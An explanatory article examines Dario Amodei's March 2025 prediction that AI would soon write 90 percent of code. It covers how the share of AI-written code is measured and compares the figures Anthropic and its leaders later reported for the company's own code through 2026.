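# The 2025 prediction that AI would soon write nearly all code, and how it fared

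## What Amodei predicted in March 2025

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. People have argued ever since about whether the prediction came true and which code he meant.

Amodei started out as a physicist and later worked as a senior research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He was then vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with six other former OpenAI employees. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions and write text and programs. In early March 2025 the company, whose backers included Google and Amazon,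 raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion (Shibu, 2025, *'I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern.'*). Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so Amodei knew the tools well and had a commercial interest in them.

### The remark and its setting

Amodei made the prediction at an evening event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. Its president, Michael Froman, interviewed him in front of about 150 people, with some 350 more online. Much of the official transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, concerns national security, chip exports and competition with China. Amodei made the remark about code in reply to a question about jobs. Froman asked where he stood between a future in which people could do far more than they can now and one in which "everyone's going to be sitting on their sofa collecting UBI" (universal basic income,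 a regular payment from the state to everybody).

Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two. He drew some hope for workers from comparative advantage, the economists' principle that a person whom a rival beats at every task can still earn a living at the tasks where the rival's lead is smallest. His example was programming, one of the areas where AI was advancing fastest. He told Froman that Anthropic was finding that the world was not far from a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He then made a broader but more tentative prediction, that in twelve months "we may be in a world where" AI writes "essentially all of the code".

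Counted from the day of the event, the 90 percent forecast fell due between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the twelve-month period ended on 10 March 2026. Only the 90 percent forecast was a prediction in the ordinary sense. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, converted it into rough odds. If Amodei's middle guess was about four and a half months, he was giving something like a 65 percent chance that AI would reach the mark within six. The twelve-month statement can't be converted this way because Amodei said only that the outcome "may" happen, which rules out very little.

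Amodei gave a probability only for a much larger claim he made earlier in the conversation, that within two to four years AI models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. He put it at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", and said that progress might stop within months and people might spend ten years laughing at him.

Amodei immediately qualified these predictions. A programmer would still have to specify the program's purpose and overall design, work out how it would fit with code other people had written, and judge whether the design was secure. As long as people had to do this work, he thought, AI would make them more productive. But he expected that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", first in programming and then in every other industry. He gave no date for this. So by his own account, programmers would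 still have had work to do even if both of his dated claims had come true on time.

### How programmers make software

A program is text that programmers write in a programming language, with roughly one instruction per line. A single line might tell a shop's website to add sales tax to the total. A large company's software can run to many millions of lines, which its programmers keep in a shared codebase.

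To change a program, a programmer edits a private copy of the relevant files and runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the main one still behaves as it should. The programmer then submits the proposed changes as a pull request. A colleague reviews it and may ask for corrections. Once the colleague approves, somebody merges the changes into the shared codebase, where other programmers build on them. A release delivers the new version to users, after which somebody has to watch for faults and repair them. Merged code is code that has passed this review. Programmers also write a lot of code that is never reviewed, such as a script that charts the results of one experiment and is then deleted.

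Amodei's 90 percent was the share of a body of code, usually counted in lines, that an AI system wrote. It did not cover reviewing, testing or deciding what to build. The share of the job spent writing code varies a lot. Shibu found software engineers on Reddit who put that share at about half or more, which is anecdotal but gives an idea of how much of the work the figure leaves out.

In March 2025, the familiar AI tools for programmers were chatbots and autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code for the programmer to accept or ignore. Coding agents, AI systems that can be given a task and then edit files, run code and correct their own errors, were only just arriving. Anthropic had released its own agent, Claude Code, as a research preview, an early version for people to try, on 24 February, two weeks before Amodei spoke.

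Ten days later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of rival OpenAI, guessed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that AI's share of code was already "past 50%" in many companies. He offered no measurement for that figure. He expected the big change to come from agentic coding, which he said "no one's doing for real yet" because the models were not good enough. Together, his remarks suggest that Amodei was betting on agentic coding. Autocomplete can write many lines while a person steers, but for AI to write 90% of code, most programmers would probably have to start delegating whole tasks, using tools that hardly anyone had yet used seriously.

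### Which code Amodei meant

Amodei said "the code" without saying whose. He may have meant all the code written in the world, the code written by professional software developers, or the code written at Anthropic. His sentence sets no limit, which supports the broadest reading. The question was about employment, which suggests he meant the profession as a whole. But he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which sounds as if he was describing Anthropic.

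The forecast is much bolder if it covers all code than if it covers only Anthropic's. Anthropic's engineers build the tools, get new models first and have strong reasons to use them heavily, while a bank with decades-old software and strict rules about who may change it will adopt them later. Redwood Research read the forecast as a claim about Anthropic, which it called the charitable reading, but granted that applying it to all professional software engineering was also reasonable. Fortune (2026) graded the forecast separately for Anthropic's code and for code overall.

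On the widest reading, the forecast could come true without programmers handing over any of their existing work. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post for the forecast's first anniversary, John Gruber pointed out that people use AI to make apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers type as many lines as they did a year ago and AI adds ten times as many, AI's share is ten elevenths, or 91 percent. The forecast would then be correct, but it would have very little to do with the question Froman had asked.

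Most people who repeated the forecast left all this out, and they tended to make the forecast broader and firmer. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote three days after the event of "90% of all the code produced". The article quoted the "may" sentence correctly and included the islands, but the caption under Amodei's photograph stated without a "may" that AI would be writing all code in a year. Shibu's article in Entrepreneur, a day later, changed "may" to "will" and "essentially all" to "every line of code". Shibu did report that developers would still be needed for design, but the headline mentioned only that AI "will take over a crucial part" of their jobs within a year.

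Later accounts changed Amodei's forecast, so it should be judged from the transcript. In the interview with Altman, Stratechery's Ben Thompson attributed to Amodei and an OpenAI executive the view that AI would write 99 percent of code by about the end of the year. Amodei had given neither that number nor that date. Later that year, The Information said he had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of "all code", and in January 2026 Fortune gave the window as six to nine months.

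### What other executives expected

The first prominent dissent came within a day. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, told an audience at the South by Southwest festival in Texas that AI's share of code would be "more like 20-30%". In remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *IBM CEO Doesn't Think AI Will Replace Programmers Anytime Soon*, he said that some uses were really simple, but that in an equal number of complicated ones the share was "going to be zero". IBM's own account of the festival, *AI and quantum computing*, puts his estimate closer to 30 percent. Krishna also argued that a company whose programmers get more done will want more software and will gain market share. He and Amodei had fairly similar views on jobs in the near term, since both expected AI to make programmers more productive, but they disagreed about how much code AI would write and whether the remaining human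 work would last.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, sounded as optimistic as Amodei but was more careful about scope. In January he said he expected an AI agent with the abilities of "a good mid-level engineer" to arrive in 2025. On 29 April, at a Meta conference that GeekWire (2025) covered, he guessed that within the next year AI would do "maybe half the development" of Llama, Meta's family of AI models. He had no current figure for Meta as a whole. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) later cited this guess alongside Amodei's 90 percent and specified that it applied to one project.

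Zuckerberg went a little further in a podcast interview released the same day, Dwarkesh Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code that went into Meta's effort to automate Llama research. He stressed that he meant something beyond autocomplete, a system that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than a very good member of the team. The interview's headline, with the words "most Meta code in 18 months", broadened his claim from one research effort to the whole company, much as Amodei's claim had grown.

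Two other forecasts from that spring resemble Amodei's but are hard to compare with it. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, expected coding to be automated before 2027 and said that 2025 was the year AI would become better than humans at programming "forever". His evidence, in Business Today's *'Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as...'* (2025), was that OpenAI's models had, by his account, risen from about millionth in the world to 175th in competitive programming. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so a high rank is weak evidence about work inside a codebase of millions of lines, and Weil himself thought that people would still choose which problems to solve. Among the executives who put a figure on AI's share of code, Amodei stood out mostly for how soon he expected it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted a higher share, 95 percent,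 but by 2030, and added that "Authorship is still going to be human", as TechSpot reported.

### Why the number mattered beyond jobs

AI laboratories do most of their work through code, which collects and cleans training data, spreads training over thousands of chips, runs experiments and scores the results. If AI could do the programming, it might soon do much of the research that leads to better AI, which would then speed up the next round of research. Patel told Zuckerberg that many people at the leading laboratories believe this argument. On this view, once software engineering and AI research were fully automated, a laboratory could run millions of copies of its AI engineer and make progress like that from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months instead of years. People who took the argument seriously saw Amodei's forecast as a hint of how soon this might begin.

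Zuckerberg called the argument "pretty compelling" and said it was why Meta had a big coding effort. But he doubted that code was the only constraint, because data centres also need buildings, permits and electricity, which AI cannot supply by writing code. He also described a Meta team that had tried to automate the experiments that improve its advertising system, using software that would study every past experiment and propose new ones. The engineers already had more good ideas than they could test, because each test used computing power and needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of users. The AI's proposals would therefore have to be better than the best human ones in the queue to be even marginally useful.

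At the Council, Amodei described Anthropic's safety research, including its work on interpretability (looking inside a model to find out why it does what it does) and its checks on whether a model could help an unskilled person build a biological weapon. Researchers do much of this by writing programs, so AI that writes code could speed it up along with the lab's other work. People would then also rely on AI to build the tools they use to check AI, and Amodei told the same audience that he did not think it safe to assume such systems would do exactly what their designers wanted.

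## How the share of code written by AI is counted

The 90 percent in Amodei's forecast is the number of lines AI wrote divided by all the lines in some body of code over some period. Checking it requires deciding which lines belong in the total, then crediting each one to an AI or a person. Amodei did neither on stage, and these choices can change the result a great deal. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that over four weeks in March 2025, the month he spoke, Google's code-completion tool wrote 28.7 percent of its engineers' code if the total includes text they pasted, and 70.6 percent if it doesn't.

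### What belongs in the total

Merged code is the easiest total to defend because a reviewer has accepted every line, and the shared codebase includes a record of who submitted it and when. But merged code can include files that neither a person nor an AI wrote, and it leaves out code that programmers ran once and deleted.

A hypothetical team merges 10,000 lines of code in one week. AI wrote 6,000 of them, people wrote 3,000, and ordinary software generated the other 1,000. Programmers have used such software for decades, for example to turn a database description into the repetitive code that stores and fetches records. That week the team also produces 20,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 19,000 written by AI and 1,000 by people.

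| Lines in the total | Written by AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Merged, without generated files | 6,000 | 9,000 | 67% |
| Merged, plus scripts | 25,000 | 30,000 | 83% |
| Merged, plus scripts, without generated files | 25,000 | 29,000 | 86% |

All four percentages are correct, and an executive could quote any of them as "the share of our code written by AI". The scripts affect the result most because there are so many of them. If the team writes twice as many scripts the next week, with the same mix and the same merged code, the share with scripts rises from 83 to 88 percent while the merged share stays at 60. An agent can write a script in minutes, so this could happen without the team getting much more done.

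Two of Anthropic's public figures differ in this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts AI's share of merged lines at more than 80 percent for May 2026, while the company's leaders reach 90 percent or more by including scripts and experimental code. The total used for the lower figure also includes generated files, as in the top row of the table, which lowers the percentage slightly further.

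Unlike a bank or a retailer, an AI company must also decide whether to count the code its models write during training. Developers train models to program partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts exercises repeatedly and the training process rewards the attempts that work. The model writes a vast amount of code this way, most of which nobody uses. Adding a million such lines to the invented team's merged code would raise AI's share above 99 percent, even though the engineers had done the same work.

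The share also depends on whether the total covers new code or all the code a company owns. Suppose a company has ten million lines written by people and adds 100,000 lines a month, 90 percent of them written by AI. After a year, AI has written 90 percent of the new code but slightly less than 10 percent of the total. Amodei was talking about code that AI "is writing", which most naturally means new code, and both Google and Anthropic report on new code.

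### Greenblatt's definition

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the October 2025 post from Redwood Research, took the forecast to be about Anthropic. He thought the count should include code from the sort of work that employees there "sometimes do or might otherwise have done". He would probably measure it by what goes into the relevant repositories, where a company keeps its code. By merged code he meant code in a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy in some way.

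That test excludes the code that models write during reinforcement learning, since no employee would have written it. Greenblatt also left out synthetic data, meaning material that AI produces in bulk for training other AI. Some of this material is itself software, which makes the boundary hard to draw. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. If a model produces thousands of them by a fixed procedure, Greenblatt would call the output data, but he would count the code if the model develops an environment that an Anthropic employee might plausibly have built. He didn't extend this to work that the company would have given to contractors.

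He was less sure about one-off code that nobody merges, and "probably" excluded it because it is hard to measure and people don't usually have it in mind when they talk about how many lines an engineer has written. He thought the total would ideally include some of it, such as code for running valuable experiments. Much of a researcher's programming is of this kind, so the share of merged code is a rather poor guide to how much research work AI does. Excluding one-off code also lowers the estimate considerably. Greenblatt guessed that AI wrote something like 50 percent of Anthropic's merged code at the time, but probably closer to 90 percent of all code that was of any use.

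Greenblatt was generous to Amodei in counting extra code that nobody would have written without AI, the sort Gruber later pointed to, as long as it was a kind of code that people do write. His example was web pages for viewing experiment results, which an engineer can now get by describing them to an AI.

Nobody can tell from a log which code falls under "might otherwise have done." Two careful people would classify some of the code differently, and they would disagree more often as AI took on jobs that had never been worth an engineer's time. Greenblatt offered a cruder version that avoids most of this disagreement by excluding the teams that make environments and synthetic data and counting only merged code. For the invented team, that gives 60 percent, or 67 percent after also excluding the generated files, which no employee would have written by hand.

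### Units and populations

Most people count lines, but programmers can spread one instruction over five lines or put five instructions on one, and a wordier version of the same program counts for more. Counting characters removes the effect of line breaks but not of wordiness. Some researchers count functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, but these can range from three lines to three hundred.

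Another option is to count commits, which are sets of changes that a programmer saves together. If people make nine commits of 20 lines each and an AI makes one of 820, AI has made 10 percent of the commits and written 82 percent of the lines. If AI agents mostly made small repairs, their share of commits would be larger than their share of lines. None of these units counts deleting code as a contribution, though replacing 500 muddled lines with 50 clear ones is often useful work.

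People then apply a number that is sound for one group to a larger one. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* traces the popular claim that AI writes 41 percent of all code. GitHub, the site where much of the world's programming takes place, had published a figure for how much code users of its autocomplete tool, Copilot, were accepting from it. The technology entrepreneur Emad Mostaque extrapolated that figure to all code everywhere. Copilot's users were a fraction of GitHub's users at the time, and they had chosen to program with AI. It is easy to make the same mistake with Google's figures, which cover only the company's own new code, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out.

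A company can combine its teams' figures by pooling all their lines or by averaging the teams' percentages. If one team merges 9,000 lines, 90 percent of them by AI, and two others merge 500 lines each, 20 percent by AI, the pooled share is 83 percent and the average is 43 percent. The pooled share is the right measure of who writes the company's code, but a few enthusiastic teams can dominate it. The average better measures how widely teams have adopted AI. Counting only the teams with the highest shares is worse than either method. Greenblatt believed that some teams at Anthropic were at about 90 percent in October 2025, but that they were a minority.

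### Who wrote a line

Calculating AI's share requires a total and a way to identify which lines AI wrote. Google has described its method more fully than most companies. Its engineers work in an editor that logs what they type, what they paste and which AI suggestions they accept. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) divided the number of characters in accepted suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. By that formula, AI completed 50 percent of the characters in mid-2024, which means that engineers accepted as many characters as they typed. Chandra and Tabachnyk called this kind of percentage a "rough measure of impact".

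In the 2026 paper, on which Tabachnyk also worked, the total in the main formula now included pasted text, except for whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. The paper also gives the result without pastes. Comparing the two results shows that out of every 100 characters in the larger total, about 29 came from accepted suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting.

It isn't clear whether the calculation should include the 59. Moving a block of code from one file to another produces nothing new, which is a reason to leave it out, but an engineer who copies a colleague's solution has at least chosen it. Some pasted code also comes from chatbots. Under the newer formula, a short pasted chatbot answer lowers AI's share, and a very long one is excluded.

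Editor logs don't depend on anyone's memory or guesses, but they count AI's characters when a suggestion is accepted, even if the engineer later deletes them. The average suggestion that Google's engineers accepted was 62 characters long. If an engineer accepts one of that length and then replaces 40 of its characters with 40 others, the log records 62 characters from AI and 40 from the engineer, which makes AI's share 61 percent. AI wrote only 22 of the 62 characters that remain, or 35 percent. The log also counts code that the engineer abandons before review. Logs suit autocomplete much better than coding agents, which can edit files without anybody pressing a key to accept a suggestion. A company that kept counting only accepted suggestions while its programmers moved to agents could see AI's measured share fall while its real share rose.

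Autocomplete also raises a subtler problem, because it often suggests words the programmer has already decided to type. In those cases it just saves some keystrokes. Tabachnyk and colleagues raised AI's share by 41 percent in relative terms without making the AI better at programming. They added a cache, which stored recent predictions and reused them as the engineer typed. If the tool had suggested "Build" after a B and the engineer then typed a u, it could offer the remaining "ild" at once. More suggestions appeared in time to be useful, and engineers accepted a larger proportion of them.

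Code written by agents has to be counted another way, and the simplest is to label it. Claude Code and similar tools can add a line to a commit's message naming the AI as co-author, and anyone with access to the codebase can then count the labeled commits. This count is too low if programmers switch the label off or copy an agent's work into their own commits, and too high if, for example, a person wrote 300 lines of a 400-line commit but the agent is credited with all 400. Anthropic counts the lines it can attribute to Claude and acknowledges gaps in its attribution system. It considers its 80 percent figure conservative because any line it fails to trace is counted as not written by Claude.

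Outsiders usually have neither logs nor reliable labels. They can train a classifier, a program that learns from samples of human and AI code to guess the author from the style. A study in *Science* that Dubach cites used this method to estimate AI's share of functions in the programming language Python that American contributors had put on GitHub. No other method here works well on strangers' code, but the classifier's mistakes can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 percent of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10 percent of human ones. If AI wrote 20 percent of the functions, the classifier flags 26 percent (18 correctly and 8 by mistake). If AI wrote 90 percent, it flags 82 percent.

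Researchers who know a classifier's error rates can correct for them. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If a classifier flags 26 percent of all code, and it catches 90 percent of AI code but wrongly flags 10 percent of human code, the true AI share is 16 divided by 0.8, or 20 percent. However, researchers measure the error rates on samples whose authors they know, and these measurements go out of date. A new model may write in a style the classifier wasn't trained on, and people who read AI code all day may start to write like it.

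The remaining method is to survey people who work in technology. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI accounted for 42 percent of the code they had committed or contributed in 2025. Surveys reach ordinary companies that publish no figures, but the results depend heavily on the wording. According to EconoTimes, Sonar's figure covers code that AI "generated or significantly assisted", so a function that a person wrote with substantial help from a chatbot could count in full. Some respondents managed developers and may have been guessing about other people's work. An average of personal estimates also gives someone who writes 50 lines a week the same weight as someone who writes 5,000.

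Programmers' memories are also a weak basis for measuring the share of code written by AI. Anthropic cites research by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. METR studied speed rather than shares of code, but a programmer who estimates a share at the end of the year relies on much the same impressions.

None of these methods handles lines with two authors well. Suppose an AI writes a 40-character line that adds sales tax, and a programmer corrects one digit of the rate. Version control, the software that keeps a codebase's history, normally shows who last changed each line, so a count based on it credits the programmer with the whole line. Google's formula credits AI with 40 characters out of 41. A count based on labels depends on whose commit the line is in. The programmer's digit may well have turned a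 wrong program into a correct one, and no rule for dividing up characters can reflect that.

The reverse is just as common. A person writes a 200-line file and asks an agent to rename something that appears on 60 of the lines. If credit goes to whoever changed a line last, AI is counted as having written 30 percent of the file, even though every idea in it is the person's. Google's Transform Code tool handles requests of this kind, editing code based on written instructions. The instructions average 37 characters, and one example in the paper is just "fix". They contain the human part of the decision, but they aren't counted in the fraction because they aren't code.

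### What the number is good for

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 measures of how far AI has taken over the work of developing AI, and the share of code written by AI is not one of them. The measures include how researchers divide their time, how much an AI company spends on computing compared with staff, and what AI systems are allowed to do without a person's approval. These come closer to what people want to learn from the share of code, but several would be hard to collect. Tracking researchers' time, for example, would require special software and raise privacy problems. Chan and colleagues don't think any single measure is enough.

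The share of code is easier to measure than the total speed-up. A company that already keeps logs can calculate it every week for every team, using the same method each time. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could convert a share of code into a gain in speed, but he thought that some versions of the measure might be worth tracking because they carry some information and are easier to obtain. He wanted Anthropic to publish its number in a formal document, such as a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model), and to say precisely what the number covered.

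If a company's system misses a tenth of AI's lines every year, its figures will be too low but will still show whether AI's share is rising or falling. A change of definition can make the comparison misleading. Google's engineers published their 50 percent figure in June 2024, and that October the company said that AI generated about a quarter of its code, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Compared directly, the two figures would wrongly suggest that AI's role at Google had halved in four months. The October figure probably included pasted text in the total, since it is close to the 28.7 percent that Google's engineers got with pastes the following March.

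Google's engineers avoided this problem by using the share to compare two versions of their tool. To test whether it worked better with more of the surrounding code, they randomly assigned engineers to the old or new version for two weeks, with more than 2,500 people in each group. AI's share was 11 percent higher in relative terms with the new version. The acceptance rate also rose, by 5 percent. They tracked it because a tool could raise its share just by showing too many suggestions. The share was calculated the same way for both groups, including the treatment of pastes, so the formula's oddities could hardly explain the difference between them.

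## What Anthropic has reported about its own code

In June 2026, fifteen months after Amodei's forecast, Anthropic published a figure for its own code and explained what it covered. Until then, outsiders mostly had to rely on remarks by its leaders and engineers in interviews, at conferences and on social media. The speakers gave figures ranging from 70 to 100 percent and seldom said which code they were counting.

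### From a few percent to "absolutely true"

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, the percentage of the company's merged code written by Claude was "in the low single digits", according to Anthropic's June 2026 report. Engineers at the time copied Claude's suggestions into their files by hand. Anthropic hasn't explained how its count treats pasted code, so the true share may have been somewhat higher.

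If Amodei's forecast was about Anthropic, he was predicting that AI's share of the company's code would rise from a few percent to 90 percent within six months. He had some early evidence. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Fortune in January 2026 that the tool "just immediately took off" when his colleagues first tried it about a year earlier (Nolan, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, 2026).

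The six months ended in September 2025. The Redwood Research post quotes Amodei as saying that month that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He added that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. The range he gave is wide, since people would write 30 percent of the code at one end and 10 percent at the other. Greenblatt suspected that Amodei had only a vague sense of the number and had put it in a "somewhat misleading/hype-y way".

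In October Amodei made a stronger claim and then qualified it, in an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Amodei said that although some people thought his forecast was wrong, it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff began to restate this as 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

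That reply changed the claim substantially, because a company can have many teams at 90 percent and still be far below 90 percent overall. News reports mostly used the first statement. Greenblatt didn't blame the journalists, since Amodei had never clearly corrected himself. But Greenblatt thought a careful reader of the whole exchange could get roughly the right idea.

Amodei was more consistent about jobs. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes him as saying that if Claude writes 90 percent of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers", who can write the hardest tenth themselves, edit, or supervise a group of AI models.

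### Greenblatt's estimate

At The Curve, an AI conference, an Anthropic employee also claimed that AI wrote 90 percent of the company's code. In the Redwood Research post that October, Greenblatt called this claim "straightforwardly false". He guessed that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged lines across the company, and about 90 percent on a minority of teams. If every useful script counted, his guess for the whole company was closer to 90 percent.

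His estimate is compatible with Amodei's revised statement to Benioff. Suppose Anthropic had 100 teams that each merged the same amount of code. If AI wrote 90 percent of the code on 40 teams and 25 percent on the other 60, its share across the company would be 51 percent. Those 40 teams could fairly be called "many" even though they would be a minority.

Greenblatt had limited evidence. He listed Amodei's public statements, the claim at The Curve and private discussions with Anthropic employees, but no logs or measurements. He presented the estimate as his "current understanding". Readers can't check what the employees told him, and an engineer who knows one team well may not know the company's total. Greenblatt also had a small stake in the answer, because he had predicted that Amodei would be wrong.

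Even so, Anthropic's later data support him more than the employee. By the company's count, Claude's share of merged lines rose from a few percent in February 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. If the rise was steady, the share was somewhat above 40 percent in October 2025, about halfway through that period. This is only a rough check, since adoption may not have been steady. But if the share had reached 90 percent by October, it would have had to stall or fall over the next seven months, while Anthropic's engineers were getting several stronger models.

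### Engineers who stopped writing code

The highest figures came from the team that builds Claude Code. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a 2025 talk at the QCon software conference in San Francisco, Wolff said the team used its own tools to ship 90 percent of its production code, the code that users run.

Claude's share of Cherny's own code was higher still. On 27 December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted him as saying that he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days and that Claude had written every line. The pull requests added 40,000 lines, an average of about 150 each, and removed 38,000, so much of the work must have replaced or deleted existing code. Counting only new lines would put Claude's output at 40,000, although the codebase grew by only 2,000.

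A month later Cherny made nearly the same claim for the whole company, putting the share at "pretty much 100%". But a spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was between 70 and 90 percent, and that Claude Code wrote about 90 percent of its own code. The spokesperson's answer is probably the better guide, since Cherny was generalizing from a team that had strong reasons to use the tool heavily. Amodei had given the same 70 to 90 percent range in September. Coding agents had improved a lot in those four months, so the September figure was probably too high, unless the share had risen a lot while staying within that wide range.

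In January 2026 Anthropic also launched Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, which can manage the files on their computers. Cherny said his team had built it in about a week and a half, "largely" with Claude Code. The speed is impressive, but Cowork was an easy case for a coding agent because it was a small new product, had little old code to fit in with, and was closely based on a product the team already had.

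Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month that some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code and now edited what the models produced. Anthropic's June report quoted an employee who said in May that they hadn't written any code for about five months, which means they stopped around December 2025. Cherny had stopped in about November. Both dates are close to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cherny was using, so some engineers may have stopped writing code because the models had improved. But these people were probably among the heaviest users of the models, and neither Amodei nor Anthropic said how many of them there were.

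### Writing lines and finishing tasks

Amodei discussed the forecast at more length in an interview with Patel on 13 February 2026. He said it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but he didn't give a date or say which code he was counting. He also said he had made the forecast "eight or nine months" earlier, though it was eleven months old.

Patel had asked how much a count of lines could tell anyone about productivity. He pointed to compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into instructions a computer can run. In a sense, compilers already write all software, and nobody concludes from this that they have replaced programmers. Amodei agreed and called 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion". He then listed some much stronger ones:

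- AI writes 100 percent of the lines. Amodei thought the step up from 90 percent made a big difference to productivity.
- AI does 90 percent of software engineering tasks from start to finish, including setting up the computers, testing features and writing memos.
- AI does 100 percent of the tasks that software engineers do today. Amodei thought engineers could still find new work at a higher level, such as managing AI.
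- Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent. He expected this to happen eventually.

Claude can write nearly all the code for a task without completing the whole task. For example, an engineer might ask Claude to add a new payment method to a website, and Claude might write 95 of the 100 lines. The engineer then writes the other five, sets up a test account with the bank, finds out why the first payment failed and explains the change to the support staff. Counting lines can also leave out some of Claude's help. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that they used Claude most often to fix errors and learn about the codebase, and learning about code adds no lines to it.

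Amodei had drawn much the same distinction in the original conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he described the design and security work that programmers would still have to do. That counts against any accusation that he called the test weak only after people disputed the result. His complaint that people mistook a forecast about lines of code for one about jobs is fair, although he made the forecast in answer to a question about jobs.

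He also expected AI to take over whole tasks soon. At Davos he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. Speaking to Patel a few weeks later, he estimated that end-to-end coding was one or two years away.

### The June 2026 report

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. It reported that, as of May, Claude had authored more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. A footnote specified that this company-wide figure for the month measured lines merged to production that the company could attribute to Claude.

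The same footnote reconciled this figure with the leaders' public estimate of "90% or more", which also included scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt had made the same distinction eight months earlier. But when Benioff pressed him, Amodei said that the figure varied between teams and didn't mention scripts. The footnote's explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that Amodei had scripts in mind all along.

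Favaro and Clark called the 80 percent figure conservative because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the total includes automatically generated files. The report doesn't give the size of either effect, but fairly small ones would be enough to raise Claude's share to 90 percent. In a hypothetical batch of 100 merged lines, the system credits 80 to Claude and misses three more, ordinary software generated eight, and people wrote the other nine. Claude then wrote 83 of the 92 lines that weren't automatically generated, or 90 percent. If the system had missed only one line and software had generated only one, Claude's share would be 82 percent.

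Other errors could inflate the figure, such as crediting Claude with a whole commit that a person partly wrote, or counting every line of an old file as new because Claude moved it. Anthropic hasn't described its method in enough detail for outsiders to tell how often this happens. Its two reasons are sound, but they don't prove that the figure is too low overall.

Favaro and Clark reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

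### How the figures spread, and what came next

Some who repeated the June figures were less careful. The Decoder gave both numbers correctly in its article but put "over 90" percent in the headline. In August, State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced a post that had presented the share of code as a share of staff. According to the post, Anthropic's president had revealed that 80 percent of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". The June report contains no such figure. Claude can write 80 percent of a company's code while a much smaller share of its engineers relies on it, if a few enthusiasts merge most of the lines.

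In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). That figure measures who directs the work, so it can't be compared with a share of lines of code.

A newer figure came in October but covered only the Claude Code team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported that Claude was writing roughly 90 percent of the team's code. The team's own post, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), prompted the article and dealt with how to minimize human review time without letting more faults through.

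The figures are easier to compare when they are grouped by what they cover.

| What the figure covers | When | Share written by AI | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company, merged code | Before late February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| Whole company, merged code | October 2025 | About 50% | Greenblatt |
| Whole company, merged code | May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| Whole company, coverage unclear | September 2025 | 70–90% | Amodei |
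| Whole company, coverage unclear | January 2026 | 70–90% | Spokesperson |
| Whole company, coverage unclear | January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Cherny |
| Whole company, with scripts | June 2026 | 90% or more | Leaders' estimate, in Anthropic's footnote |
| Claude Code team | 2025 | 90% | Wolff |
| Claude Code team | January 2026 | About 90% | Spokesperson |
| Claude Code team | October 2026 | Roughly 90% | InfoQ |

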